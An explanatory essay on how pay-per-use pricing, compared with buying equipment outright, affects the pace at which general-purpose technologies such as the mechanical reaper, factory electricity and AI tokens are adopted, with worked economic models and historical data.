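# How pay-per-use pricing changes the pace of general-purpose technology adoption

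## What pay-per-use pricing is and how the lag to adoption is measured

Under pay-per-use pricing, or metered pricing, a customer pays for each unit of a service, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity or an hour of computer time, and does not own the equipment that supplies it. The main alternative is capital purchase, in which the customer buys the equipment before using it and bears the loss if it proves useless. A mill owner who wanted electric motors around 1900 could buy a generator and an engine to turn it, or connect the mill to a power company's lines and pay for current. Similarly, a firm that wants to use artificial intelligence (AI) today can buy servers with specialised chips and run a model itself, or send text to a supplier's model and pay by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one.

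Users can start more easily when they pay for electricity or AI tokens as they use them, but it is less clear whether they also get worthwhile results sooner. Economists have mostly found long delays with earlier general-purpose technologies. It is natural to hope that AI will avoid these delays because its users have so little to buy first.

### From purchase to the meter

Purchase and pure pay-per-use lie at the two ends of a range.

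| Method | What the customer pays | What a customer who uses nothing owes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital purchase | The whole price at the start | The whole price | Buying a car |
| Rental | A periodic charge for a whole machine | The full charge | Leasing an office photocopier |
| Flat subscription | A periodic charge for access to a shared service | The full charge | A gym membership |
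| Two-part tariff | A fixed charge plus a price per unit | The fixed charge | A household electricity bill with a standing charge |
| Pure pay-per-use | A price per unit | Nothing | A coin laundry |

The bill for any period is F + pq, where F is the fixed charge, p is the price per unit and q is the number of units used. A gym membership typically has a sizeable F and a p of zero, while a coin laundry has an F of zero and charges the same p for every load. The formula does not distinguish rental from subscription. A renter gets one particular machine and is limited to its capacity, while a subscriber uses equipment that the supplier shares among many customers.

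Suppliers mix these types. For example, a customer who promises a minimum spend in return for a lower unit price is partly like a renter, paying for capacity that may sit idle. Metered pricing also covers only what the supplier provides, so a mill owner who bought electricity still had to buy motors.

Most theory about how technologies spread was developed for technologies that adopters buy outright. In *Innovation and Diffusion* (2004), a review of that theory, the economist Bronwyn Hall describes the decision as a choice between adopting now and adopting later. The benefits arrive over years, while most of the costs come at the start and can't be recovered, so a cautious buyer has a reason to wait. Hall notes that some technologies also carry an ongoing fee, but that it is usually much smaller than the initial cost. Under pay-per-use pricing, customers pay the supplier mostly as they use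 the technology, though they still can't recover the time their staff spend learning it.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists call electricity and computing general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard definition in a paper that circulated from 1992 and was published in a journal in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, summarize its three tests: the technology spreads to most sectors, it keeps improving and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, apply the same tests to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and find "suggestive evidence" that it passes.

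Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw have a longer list of criteria. The latest version, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, has six. The technology develops together with a cluster of others that support it, as computers help engineers to design better chips. It makes a further cluster of inventions possible. Some of those inventions change the economy or society at large. It has no close substitutes. It has many applications, or a single one that most of the economy needs, as with railways. It starts out crude, often with a narrow range of uses.

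Historians have objected that the category of general-purpose technologies is arbitrary. Alexander Field pointed out that a single-purpose machine such as the cotton gin can matter enormously, while the felt-tipped pen is useful everywhere and matters little. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen does not qualify because it has substitutes, but they concede that general-purpose technologies differ from others only in degree. The substitutes test is awkward to apply to individual uses. Gas refrigerators, for example, competed with electric ones, and Hall describes them as apparently efficient machines that lost out because large electrical firms backed the alternative. The test works better for a technology as a whole, since gas could not replace electricity in uses such as computing.

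The supplier of a general-purpose technology delivers only part of what the user needs, and this matters most for the speed of adoption. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote that most such technologies open up "new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions" (quoted in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023, *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*). An electric motor may cut a factory's energy bill as soon as it runs, but the larger gains come when somebody works out a better way to use it. Economists call this invention by users "co-invention". New uses enlarge the market for the technology, which encourages its makers to improve it, and the improvements make further uses worth inventing.

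Co-invention requires complementary investment, which is the spending on buildings, training, software and new routines without which the technology yields little. This spending can far exceed the price of the equipment. Hall cites an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson that the full cost of adopting information systems built on networked personal computers was about ten times the cost of the hardware. At that ratio, a supplier that charged for use of the hardware instead of selling it would cut the customer's initial spending by only about a tenth.

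The ratio varies between technologies, however. Bekar and colleagues argue that lasers meet all six criteria but came into use from astronomy to shop checkouts without much upheaval, because they fitted into the existing economy. A general-purpose technology can therefore need little reorganisation, and the amount has to be assessed case by case.

### Three lags

The delay between when a technology first works and when a firm gets its full benefit has three parts. The release lag runs from when the technology works until it is on sale to ordinary users. The first-use lag runs from that date until a firm first puts it to real use. The reorganisation lag runs from first use until the firm has rearranged its work to get the full benefit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes similar stages for AI, starting with methods and capabilities, followed by products,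 early adoption and adaptation. He gives language models as an example of a capability and an AI code editor as an example of a product.

Keeping the lags apart guards against an easy mistake. Suppose that a technology takes two years to reach the market, that a typical firm first uses it six years later, and that the firm then needs twelve years to reorganise. The whole delay is twenty years. If a new way of paying halves the first-use lag, the delay falls to seventeen. Someone who looked only at first use would report that adoption now takes half as long, and someone who looked at the full benefit would see an improvement of 15 per cent. (The numbers are invented, but the real question has this form.)

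The start of the lag is hard to date because a general-purpose technology is a growing body of knowledge, and there is rarely one date on which it began to work. Bekar and colleagues note that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but that the year it became one is open to argument. Hall, drawing on the historian Nathan Rosenberg, points out that new technologies often have only a small advantage over old ones when they first appear. Some of what looks like hesitation is therefore users waiting for the technology to become good enough, and changing how they pay would not remove that wait.

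### Why different measures give different dates

Jovanovic and Rousseau's account of electrification shows how much the measured lag depends on the starting date. Edison invented an incandescent bulb in 1879, and the first large central power station opened in New York in 1882. They start the electrical era in 1894, when they estimate that electricity supplied one per cent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. Measures of productivity began to rise only after 1915. The lag to the productivity gain is therefore at least 33 years counted from the power station, or at least 21 counted from the one per cent mark.

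The oldest way to track a technology is to count its adopters. If M firms could use it and m of them do, adoption stands at m/M. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, explain that this measure assumes each firm decides once whether to pay an unrecoverable cost, after which it can use the technology indefinitely at no extra charge. This is the purchase model again. They also point out a weakness in this measure, which counts a company the same whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do.

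Pay-per-use makes that weakness worse. A firm that has spent a few dollars on tokens has committed far less money than one that has bought a generator, and it may stop next month, but it still counts as an adopter if the survey asks whether it has ever used AI. Counting adopters therefore overstates the spread of a metered technology relative to a purchased one.

Depth of use, meaning how much of its work a firm does with the technology, is the better guide but is harder to observe. Comin and Mestieri use payment cards to illustrate how adoption and depth of use combine. Card transactions per person equal the share of people who have a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder. Similarly, if 80 per cent of equal-sized firms each use a technology for 2 per cent of their work, a survey would find 80 per cent adoption, although the technology does 1.6 per cent of all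 the firms' work.

One measure of how deeply a country uses a technology is the usage lag, the number of years since a leading country last used the technology as little as that country does now. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years, although electricity had reached Uruguay long before. Comin and Mestieri (2018) report in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* that over the past two centuries, poor countries have narrowed the gap with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies but have fallen further behind in how much they use them.

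Metering produces a running record of units consumed, which an outright purchase does not. This record is an imperfect measure of depth of use, because a customer can use many units on trials that lead nowhere, and consumption may rise simply because the price fell.

The date when businesses adopted a technology also depends on which use is counted. Agrawal and colleagues revisit a survey of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Simple internet uses, such as email and web browsing, were somewhat more common outside the big cities, where cheap communication was most valuable. Advanced uses that required expertise to set up, such as software for managing a whole company's resources, were more common in large cities, where that expertise was easier to find.

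### The S-shaped curve

On a graph of the share of adopters against time, the line usually resembles a stretched letter S. Adoption is slow at first, speeds up, then slows again as few potential users remain. Researchers often fit a logistic curve to it:

L(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here L(t) is the share that has adopted by time t, K is the ceiling that adoption approaches, b is the speed, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Adoption reaches half its ceiling when t = −a/b. The climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years, so a b of 0.2 means 22 years and a b of 0.4 means 11. Speeds vary widely. In Hall's figures for American households, the clothes washer took more than 40 years to go from a quarter of homes to three quarters, while the video recorder took fewer than ten.

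The formula helps distinguish three things that "faster adoption" could mean. A new way of paying might start the curve earlier, make it steeper, or raise its ceiling by bringing in users who would never have bought the equipment. Measuring one of these effects reveals little about the others.

Hall gives two main explanations for the S-shaped adoption curve. In the first, potential users differ in how much they stand to gain, and each adopts when the gain exceeds the cost. As the cost falls, the few who gain most adopt first, followed by the large middle group and then those who gain least. In the second, everyone would gain equally, but people learn about the technology from existing users, so it spreads much like an infection. Because both processes produce an S-curve, finding one in the data doesn't show which is at work, or whether adopters have gained much from the technology.

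### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains why productivity statistics also mistime the gains from a new technology. When a company reorganises around machine learning, its staff may spend a year writing software, changing procedures and teaching customers to order online. The company makes fewer goods that year with the same labour and capital, and its new know-how is not recorded as an asset, so it looks less productive than it is. Some years later the know-how raises output with no recorded investment to explain the increase, and the company looks more productive than it is. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, in the shape of a J.

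For growth rates, the gap between true and measured productivity growth is the product of three quantities:

- the unrecorded investment that goes with each dollar of recorded investment
- recorded investment in the technology as a share of output
- the growth rate of that investment minus the growth rate of the capital already installed

Suppose that each recorded dollar of investment comes with two unrecorded ones, that recorded investment is 1 per cent of output, and that investment grows by 30 per cent a year while the installed stock grows by 10 per cent. Measured productivity growth is then too low by 2 × 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.4 percentage points a year. If investment later grows more slowly than the stock, measured growth is too high, and the error disappears once the two grow at the same rate. In the 2021 version of their article, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that, with hidden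 investment in computer hardware and software included, the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official figure.

The dip is a measurement effect, but it is easily confused with the reorganisation lag, which is a real delay in benefits. The two tend to occur together because the same unrecorded work causes both. A disappointing early figure could also mean that the technology is simply not very useful. To tell the difference, Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat a firm's stock market value above its recorded assets as a sign of unrecorded ones. This is reasonable as long as investors are roughly right about the technology, which is uncertain during a boom.

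Pay-per-use pricing makes the hidden investment even harder to estimate. When a firm buys servers, it records an investment, which researchers can use to estimate the unrecorded work that usually goes with it. A firm that pays by the token records a running cost instead, and the servers appear in the supplier's accounts. The customer's staff must still retrain and redesign their work, but researchers no longer have a recorded equipment purchase from which to estimate how much of this work there is.

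## How paying by use can speed up or slow down adoption

A firm that must buy a machine has to recover the cost from its own work, so a firm with little work for the machine may sensibly do without it. This is the idea behind the threshold model of adoption. Let q be the amount of work a firm does in a year, s the machine's saving on each unit of work, and A the yearly cost of owning the machine, including wear and interest. The firm buys when

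qs > A, which is the same as q > A/s

Users whose work falls below the threshold A/s don't buy the machine, however much they know about it, until their work grows, the saving rises or the machine becomes cheaper. Hiring the machine or paying per use lets them use it without buying it.

### The reaper and the size of farms

The economic historian Paul David developed the model in 1966 to explain the slow spread of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick patented rival reapers in 1833 and 1834, but American farmers bought few until the mid-1850s. David argued that most farms had been too small. Guinnane and Wright (2023), in *Paul A. David*, list the changes that put the average Midwestern farm above the threshold: farmers cleared more land, the reaper became cheaper, and harvest wages rose during the Crimean War boom.

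Most economists at the time blamed slow adoption on ignorance, which they expected to fade as news of an invention spread. David (2003) explains in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* that he assumed farmers were well informed to show that delay could arise without ignorance. Some farmers could be "rational non-adopters" whom better publicity would not have persuaded.

Alan Olmstead, another economic historian, replied that David had left out sharing. In *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, Olmstead (1975) sampled the McCormick company's sales ledgers and found that groups of buyers had jointly bought 24 per cent of the reapers in 1854 and 23 per cent in 1859. Other owners cut their neighbours' grain for money. A manufacturer's circular of 1861 quoted a customer who had used his machine on his own farm and some fifteen others.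 Advertisements are weak evidence of how common this was, since manufacturers wanted farmers to believe that a reaper would soon pay for itself. In *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, Rhodes (2016) explains Olmstead's point that if one machine served several farms, the acreage that mattered was the total it cut.

In Olmstead's sources, a Manny reaper cost $135 in cash in 1860. With a five-year life, and 6 per cent interest on half the price (the average sum tied up), it cost its owner about $31 a year. If it saved $1 of wages an acre, which is an invented figure, the threshold for buying would be 31 acres. If farmers could also hire a reaper for 62½ cents an acre, the price the same sources record for hiring a mower in 1858, hiring would save them 37½ cents an acre, even on the smallest farm. Buying would then be cheaper than hiring only above about 50 acres (A/p, where p is the hire price).

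| Acres of grain | If farmers can only buy | If farmers can also hire |
|---|---|---|
| Under 31 | Cut by hand | Hire |
| 31 to 50 | Buy | Hire |
| Over 50 | Buy | Buy |

Hiring lets small farms use machines, but it also leads some farms that would have bought machines to hire them instead. Someone who counted only machines sold could conclude that adoption had slowed.

The hire price can't fall below the cost of supplying the service. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, estimates that a reaper could cut around 110 acres a season, so a fully used machine would cost about 28 cents an acre in this example. The owner must also find customers, agree terms and haul the machine between farms. Pomfret points out that sharing removes David's threshold only if these transaction costs are zero, and that the threshold applies unchanged if they are high enough.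 He found no evidence of sharing in Ontario and suggests that the layout of farms made it difficult, but admits that the case is "far from proven".

Later research mostly supports Olmstead on sharing. Guinnane and Wright report that Olmstead and Paul Rhode counted many more small purchasers in a 1995 study and found that local markets and co-operative exchanges helped reapers to spread. Olmstead also reports in *The Diffusion of the Reaper* (1979) that correcting two of David's assumptions raises the calculated threshold by about 93 per cent, which makes it harder to argue that farms crossed it on their own in the 1850s. Still, the 1860 census shows that farms with more land used more machinery relative to their size, so hire seems to have lowered the threshold without removing it.

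Even that census pattern needs careful interpretation, because machines can also cause farms to grow. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, which covers 1910 to 1960, Olmstead and Rhode found that larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors and that adopting them made farms larger.

Renting reapers could not have removed the whole twenty-year delay, because the early machines were poor. Rhodes reports that McCormick sold two in 1840 and later admitted that they were not very useful. Pomfret compared the threshold farm size with the full range of farm sizes in Ontario and concluded that better design did most to spread the reaper there, followed by growing acreage and then by changes in wages and machine prices.

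David argued in a second study that many British fields needed drainage and a new layout before a reaper could work them, and that tenant farmers had little reason to pay for this. Before 1875, the whole investment would not have repaid a loan at 3.5 per cent. Some British landlords bought reapers for their tenants to hire, as Olmstead notes, but hiring a reaper did not remove the need for drainage.

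### The threshold that remains

*Technology Adoption* (2017), a set of lecture notes from NC State University, describes a common pattern for inputs that farmers can buy in any amount, such as fertiliser. Small farms adopt these inputs later than large ones but then catch up. They start later because learning to use an input costs about the same on any farm. Some small farms end up using more fertiliser and pesticide per acre than large ones.

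Pay-per-use customers face the same cost of learning. If it comes to L a year, a firm adopts when

q(s − p) > L, or q > L/(s − p)

If learning to work with a hired reaper and arranging its visits costs a farmer $3 a year, hiring at 62½ cents an acre saves money only on farms with more than 8 acres. At 90 cents an acre, the saving before that $3 falls to 10 cents an acre and the threshold rises to 30 acres, almost as high as for a farmer who buys a reaper. Pay-per-use pricing makes a technology worthwhile for small users only if the supplier leaves them a good part of the saving.

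### The value of waiting

In the threshold model, a firm knows how much a machine will save. A firm that doesn't know may be right to wait, even when buying looks profitable on average. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) is the standard treatment of this problem. Suppose a machine costs 100 and is equally likely to prove worth 180 or 40, and the firm will learn which in a year.

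- Buying now yields ½ × 180 + ½ × 40 − 100 = 10 on average.
- Waiting yields ½ × (180 − 100) / 1.10 ≈ 36, with next year's gains discounted at 10 per cent.

The firm that waits buys only if the news is good, so it avoids a loss of 60 half the time, but it delays any purchase by a year. In an earlier paper, Pindyck explains that a firm that buys gives up the option of waiting and should count the value of that option as part of the cost. Here the full cost of buying now is 100 + 36 = 136, which is more than the machine's average worth of 110.

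The machine's price would have to fall to about 52, slightly less than half its average worth, before buying at once became the better choice. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, reached a similar ratio in a more general model, where costs and benefits both drift unpredictably over time. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

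According to the economist Jinhua Zhao, waiting has value only when the payoff is uncertain, the firm can delay, delay brings information, and the purchase is costly to reverse. Pay-per-use pricing removes the last condition for the equipment itself. Suppose the firm can pay by use for a year, and the charges roughly equal the benefit from that year's use. The trial then has no net cost. At the end of the year the firm has the same information and the same choice as a firm that waited, so its position is also worth about 36, but it has been using the technology all along. If a trial of a few weeks settled the question, the position would be worth nearly 40, less the cost of the trial.

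The trial matters most when firms can learn about the technology only by using it. If every firm waits to see how its neighbours get on, nobody learns anything. A good second-hand market provides much of the benefit of metering. If a disappointed buyer could resell the machine for 80, buying now would yield 30 on average instead of 10.

In a pay-per-use trial, a firm can learn how well a technology performs in its present way of working, but it can't easily learn what it would gain by reorganizing its work around the technology. To find out, it has to spend money on reorganizing, and that money is as hard to recover as it was before pay-per-use pricing. Where such spending makes up most of the cost of adoption, as it did with networked computers, paying by use leaves most of the risk in place.

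Falling prices give buyers another reason to wait. Balasubramanian, Bhattacharya and Krishnan (2015), in *Pricing Information Goods*, analyse this with a two-period model in which the seller can't credibly promise to keep its price unchanged. Buyers expect a cut and some wait for it, which forces the seller to charge less from the start. A pay-per-use customer gains nothing by waiting, because they can use the product now and still pay the lower price for later use.

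### Borrowing, upgrading and pooling

A buyer who lacks the cash must borrow, and small buyers often borrow on bad terms. Farmers could buy the $135 Manny reaper for $50 down, $50 in November and $45 in January, which Olmstead calculates as interest of 29 per cent a year. If a farmer paid that rate throughout the machine's life, its yearly cost in the example above would rise from $31 to $47, and the threshold from 31 acres to 47. A farmer who can't borrow at all must save up first, however large the farm. Under pay-per-use pricing, the supplier raises the money instead, usually more cheaply. This should help young firms most, since they have little to offer a lender as security. Economists have looked for this effect among young firms that rent computing.

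Pay-per-use customers can also upgrade without scrapping equipment of their own. Suppose an old machine costs $5 an hour to run, and a new one does the same work for $7 an hour, including its purchase price. A firm that owns the old machine will keep it, because it can't recover what it paid, while a pay-per-use customer can switch straight to the new one. But the supplier owns its equipment, so it has the same reason to keep old machines running. Improvements therefore reach pay-per-use customers quickly only if suppliers compete, or if demand grows fast enough that suppliers are adding new equipment anyway.

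Pooling demand lowers the cost of supply. Suppose that each of 100 firms needs 10 units of capacity on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and wants to cover its needs up to two standard deviations above the average. Each firm on its own must install 20 units, or 2,000 in all. If their needs vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 5 × √100 = 50, so one supplier can serve all of them with 1,000 + 2 × 50 = 1,100 units, which is 45 per cent less equipment.

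Firms that share equipment need less of it in total, unless they all need it most at the same moment. Reapers came close to this case, because grain on neighbouring farms ripens at about the same time. Electricity suppliers had enough trouble with peaks that many added a demand charge, a fee based on a customer's highest use. The saving comes from sharing the equipment, so a shared service with a flat subscription would save as much if its customers used it in the same way.

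### The ticking meter

Customers may not use the technology in the same way when every use adds to the bill. Taxi passengers who watch the fare climb may enjoy the ride less than they would at a fixed price. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' model, this "ticking meter" effect is a psychological cost, T, that comes on top of the price of each use. If each use is worth s, a customer who uses the product q times gains q(s − p − T) under the meter, and qs − P after buying it outright at price P. Buying is better when

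q > P/(p + T)

A stronger dislike of paying by use therefore leads moderately heavy users to buy instead. In the reaper example, a T of 10 cents an acre would lower the threshold for buying from 50 acres to 43.

In the same model, a supplier's markup can cancel the customer's gain. The product costs the supplier nothing per use, and customers range evenly from very light to very heavy users. A monopolist that only sells the product sets a price that excludes the lighter half. If it meters instead, it can serve everyone, and it earns more as long as T is less than half of s. But it charges s − T per use, which takes the customers' entire gain. Adoption doubles in the model, but because the new users gain nothing, they could not recover any cost of learning, so in practice many would stay away.

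The result changes when two suppliers compete, one selling the product and the other charging per use. According to the appendix to *Pricing Information Goods*, the pay-per-use supplier charges only T per use when T is less than half of s. Everyone still adopts, and customers keep part of the gain. Both suppliers can earn more as T rises, because a stronger dislike of the meter makes their products less alike and so weakens competition.

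This model fixes each customer's number of uses, so it leaves out what may be the main drawback of metering, which is that it discourages use. Suppose a firm has many small tasks, with values spread evenly from 0 to 10 cents. If it owns the equipment and pays nothing extra to run it, it will use it for all of them. If it pays by use, at a price of 3 cents and a T of 1 cent, it will use it only for the 60 per cent of tasks worth more than 4 cents. If each task costs the supplier 3 cents to perform, society loses nothing when the firm skips a task worth 2 cents, but it does lose when the firm skips tasks worth between 3 and 4 cents. It also loses when the firm skips experiments that look unpromising but would have led to a better way of working, because co-invention depends on them.

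Many customers prefer flat rates, even when paying by the unit would cost them less. *Paying Too Much and Being Happy About It*, a study by Anja Lambrecht and Bernd Skiera listed in *Pricing Information Goods*, addresses this preference. It can be reasonable to prefer a flat rate, because it spares customers from thinking about the cost of each use and protects them from an unexpectedly large bill.

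How much firms need this insurance depends on why their use varies. A firm that uses more because it has more profitable work can easily afford a larger bill. Balasubramanian and colleagues find that uncertainty about how much customers will use a product lowers a monopolist's profits from selling it but not from charging for each use. Larger bills do more harm when they bring no matching benefit, as when somebody leaves a program running over a weekend. Unpredictable bills can also lead a manager with a fixed yearly budget to keep use well below what the budget allows.

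Dependence on the supplier is a more serious problem for firms that want to use a technology deeply. Suppose a firm can spend 100 to rearrange its work around a metered service, and expects to gain 30 a year for five years. Ignoring interest, the total gain of 150 makes this worthwhile. But once the firm has spent the 100, the supplier can raise its price and take half the yearly gain, and the firm would still gain more by staying than by going back. It would then recover only 75. A firm that foresees this won't spend the 100. Owning the equipment avoids this danger, as do long contracts and rival suppliers the firm could easily switch to.

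### Which lags change

These forces act at different points between the invention of a technology and its full use.

| Force | Lag it mainly affects | Expected effect of paying by use |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase threshold | First use | Shorter, most of all for small users |
| Value of waiting | First use | Shorter, most of all when the payoff is very uncertain |
| Need to borrow | First use | Shorter, most of all for young or poor firms |
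| Upgrades | Reorganisation | Shorter if better equipment makes new ways of working possible |
| Pooling | First use | Shorter if the supplier passes on the saving |
| Ticking meter and surprise bills | Reorganisation | Longer, because firms experiment less |
| Supplier's markup | First use and reorganisation | Longer, because less of the gain is left to repay learning |
| Dependence on the supplier | Reorganisation | Longer, unless contracts or competition protect the customer |

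The release lag depends on the supplier, and in theory metering could shorten or lengthen it. Metering can be more profitable than selling, which gives suppliers a reason to release a product sooner. It also lets them release an unfinished product, since disappointed customers can leave at little cost. But metering can also delay release, because a power company must build a station and lay lines before it sells anything, while an engine maker can sell engines one at a time.

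Paying by use should therefore shorten the first-use lag, and could either shorten or lengthen the reorganisation lag. Several findings would count against this account. If a cheap metered service appeared and small firms still lagged as far behind large ones, the cost of equipment was probably not what had stopped them from adopting. A narrower gap would be harder to interpret because, according to NC State University's notes, farm size also reflects wealth, credit and access to information. If metering sped up the adoption of familiar, easily resold machines as much as that of untried ones, the value of waiting would not explain the effect. A supplier could test for the ticking meter by keeping the price the same and hiding the running total from some of its customers. If those customers used no more than the others, T would be close to zero.

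Comparing adoption before and after a supplier introduces metering is a poor test of metering's effect, because the price usually falls and the technology usually improves at the same time. Experiments that vary only the payment method avoid this problem, but they rarely last long enough for researchers to see a firm reorganise.

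## Own generators and purchased power in American industry, 1890–1930

Around 1900, an American mill owner who wanted electric power could either generate it in an "isolated plant", with its own boiler, steam engine and generator, or buy it from a central station, which served many customers over a network of wires. Most factory motor capacity then ran on power made on site, but within twenty years most of it ran on purchased power. The electricity was much the same either way, so the shift comes close to a direct test of pay-per-use pricing against capital purchase, though an imperfect one because central-station power also became much cheaper.

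Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory through rotating shafts and leather belts. Small firms often had no engine. Devine (1982), in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, notes that many of them rented shaft power along with floor space in a large building. Renting let these firms avoid buying an engine even before they used electric motors, but they could only work where a landlord had one.

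Small users were the first to save money by purchasing current. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell explained that steam engines of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while engines of 500 to 1,000 horsepower burned as little as 1.5 pounds. A central station could run the large engine and pass on part of the saving. Large factories already had efficient engines of their own, and Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that steam remained cheaper for them.

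Bell gave $6 per horsepower per month as a common charge for running a motor. At that price, five horsepower cost about as much as the wages of a man to tend a small steam engine. The charge was flat for a motor of a given size, so a firm could buy power from a central station and benefit from its large engines without paying by use.

### How fast purchased power grew

Devine's horsepower figures give the following shares of all the capacity that drove machinery in American factories.

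| Year | Electric motors on own power | Electric motors on purchased power | All electric motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| 1909 | 16% | 9% | 25% |
| 1919 | 23% | 30% | 53% |
| 1929 | 28% | 50% | 78% |

Purchased electricity ran 36 per cent of factory motor capacity in 1909 and 57 per cent in 1919, and electricity made on site ran the rest. Over the same decade, electric drive rose from just under 25 per cent of all factory power capacity to just over 53 per cent, and purchased electricity powered about two thirds of the added motor capacity.

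Factories continued to generate their own power, however. The capacity of motors run on self-generated power more than doubled between 1909 and 1919 and grew by another 80 per cent in the 1920s. Between 1899 and 1904 it grew faster than the capacity of motors run on purchased power, whose share of the total fell from 37 to 28 per cent. Many of the first owners of generators were riverside mills, and water supplied most of manufacturers' generating capacity in 1899. Ten years later steam supplied 71 per cent of it. The need to buy a generator evidently did not stop the firms with the most to gain from electricity.

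These figures measure installed horsepower, which is a poor guide to the work the motors did. A factory that gave every machine its own motor often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as one that drove the same machines in a group. As more factories switched from group drive to individual motors in the 1920s, some of the growth in electric capacity came from the switch and not from any increase in work.

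### Turbines, alternating current and mergers

A central station could undercut an isolated plant only by generating on a large scale and reaching many customers, and the stations of the 1880s did neither well. They supplied direct current at low voltage, which was expensive to send more than a short distance. The power lost as heat in a given wire rises with the square of the current. Delivering the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current, which cuts the loss to a hundredth. Transformers could easily raise and lower the voltage of alternating current, so a station that produced it could serve customers many miles away.

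Larger stations then needed larger machines. Platt (1991), in *The Electric City*, a history of electricity in Chicago, describes a 5,000-horsepower steam engine from 1902 that shook hard enough to test the building's strength. The steam turbine, in which steam spins a bladed wheel instead of pushing a piston back and forth, removed this limit. Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago Edison Company, persuaded General Electric to build him a 5,000-kilowatt turbine generator when the manufacturer's largest model produced 1,000. It began running in October 1903. By 1907 the engineers could get 12,000 kilowatts from a machine of the same size and cost, and the improved model burned about a third less coal per unit of electricity. Turbines made up a tenth of American utilities' generating capacity in 1902 and just over half in 1917.

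Insull's company also bought 15 competing electricity businesses in and around central Chicago between 1892 and 1898, for $2.7 million. It usually scrapped their equipment and connected their customers to its own lines. Half of the money was for goodwill rather than tangible assets, so Insull was buying freedom from competition as well as customers. He also asked General Electric to stop selling isolated plants to anyone else in the county. Factories could still get generators, though, which limited what a local monopoly could charge them.

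Large generators produce electricity cheaply only if they are heavily used. Engineers measure this use by the load factor, which *Electrical Rates* (Watkins, 1921) defines as the ratio of average to maximum demand. Suppose a kilowatt of generating capacity costs $20 a year in interest and wear. At a load factor of 30 per cent, it produces 2,628 kilowatt-hours a year at a capital cost of 0.76 cents each. At 40 per cent, the capital cost falls to 0.57 cents per kilowatt-hour.

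Chicago's load factor rose between 1898 and 1908, mainly because of electric street railways. Demand for lighting peaked on winter evenings, while the railways also used a lot of power in the morning. By 1907 they took 56 per cent of the power company's output. The railways did not pay purely for what they used. The first to sign up, in 1902, paid less than a cent per kilowatt-hour, plus a yearly charge for its peak, and had to pay for a minimum amount of power whether it used it or not. Factories later got cheaper power partly because the railways had made this commitment.

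For industry as a whole, the decisive fall in price came later. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–1917, when utilities' rates fell substantially relative to other prices. They attribute this to large new stations, wider networks, and a shift in regulation from town governments to state commissions that made it easier for holding companies to raise money and run regional systems. For Chicago, Platt attributes the fall to economies of scale, which allowed American electricity rates to halve between 1900 and 1929 while the price of fuel and labour tripled.

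### The demand charge

Utilities sold this power at varying prices. The cost of serving a customer depended heavily on the pattern of use, and Hausman and Neufeld (1989) argue in *Engineers and Economists* that a uniform price would have been disastrous for the companies. Insull said in 1898 that he spent more time on pricing than on any other part of the business.

The solution that spread most widely was the demand charge, which utilities added to the charge for energy. A meter records the month's highest average power over any short period, typically 15 minutes. If this peak is k kilowatts and the customer uses q kilowatt-hours in the month, then

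bill = dk + pq

where d is the charge per kilowatt of peak and p is the price per kilowatt-hour. Neufeld (1987), in *Price Discrimination and the Adoption of the Electricity Demand Charge*, illustrates the method with a d of $2.50 and a p of 5 cents. The table applies these rates to two invented customers. A flour mill runs 10 kilowatts of motors for 300 hours a month, and a stone-cutting shop runs 50 kilowatts for 60 hours.

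| | Flour mill | Stone-cutting shop |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 10 kW | 50 kW |
| Energy used | 3,000 kWh | 3,000 kWh |
| Demand charge | $25 | $125 |
| Energy charge | $150 | $150 |
| Total bill | $175 | $275 |
| Average price per kWh | 5.8 cents | 9.2 cents |

The shop pays $100 more for the same amount of energy. In general, the average price is p + d/h, where h is the hours the customer would need to use the month's energy at full power. Steady users therefore pay less per unit.

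This version is called a Hopkinson rate, after the British engineer John Hopkinson. The Wright rate, which Insull adopted in Chicago in 1898, gives the same result without a separate charge. In Neufeld's example, the customer pays 10 cents for each kilowatt-hour up to the amount used in 50 hours at peak demand, and 5 cents for each one after that. The shop's first 2,500 kilowatt-hours cost $250 and its last 500 cost $25, again totaling $275.

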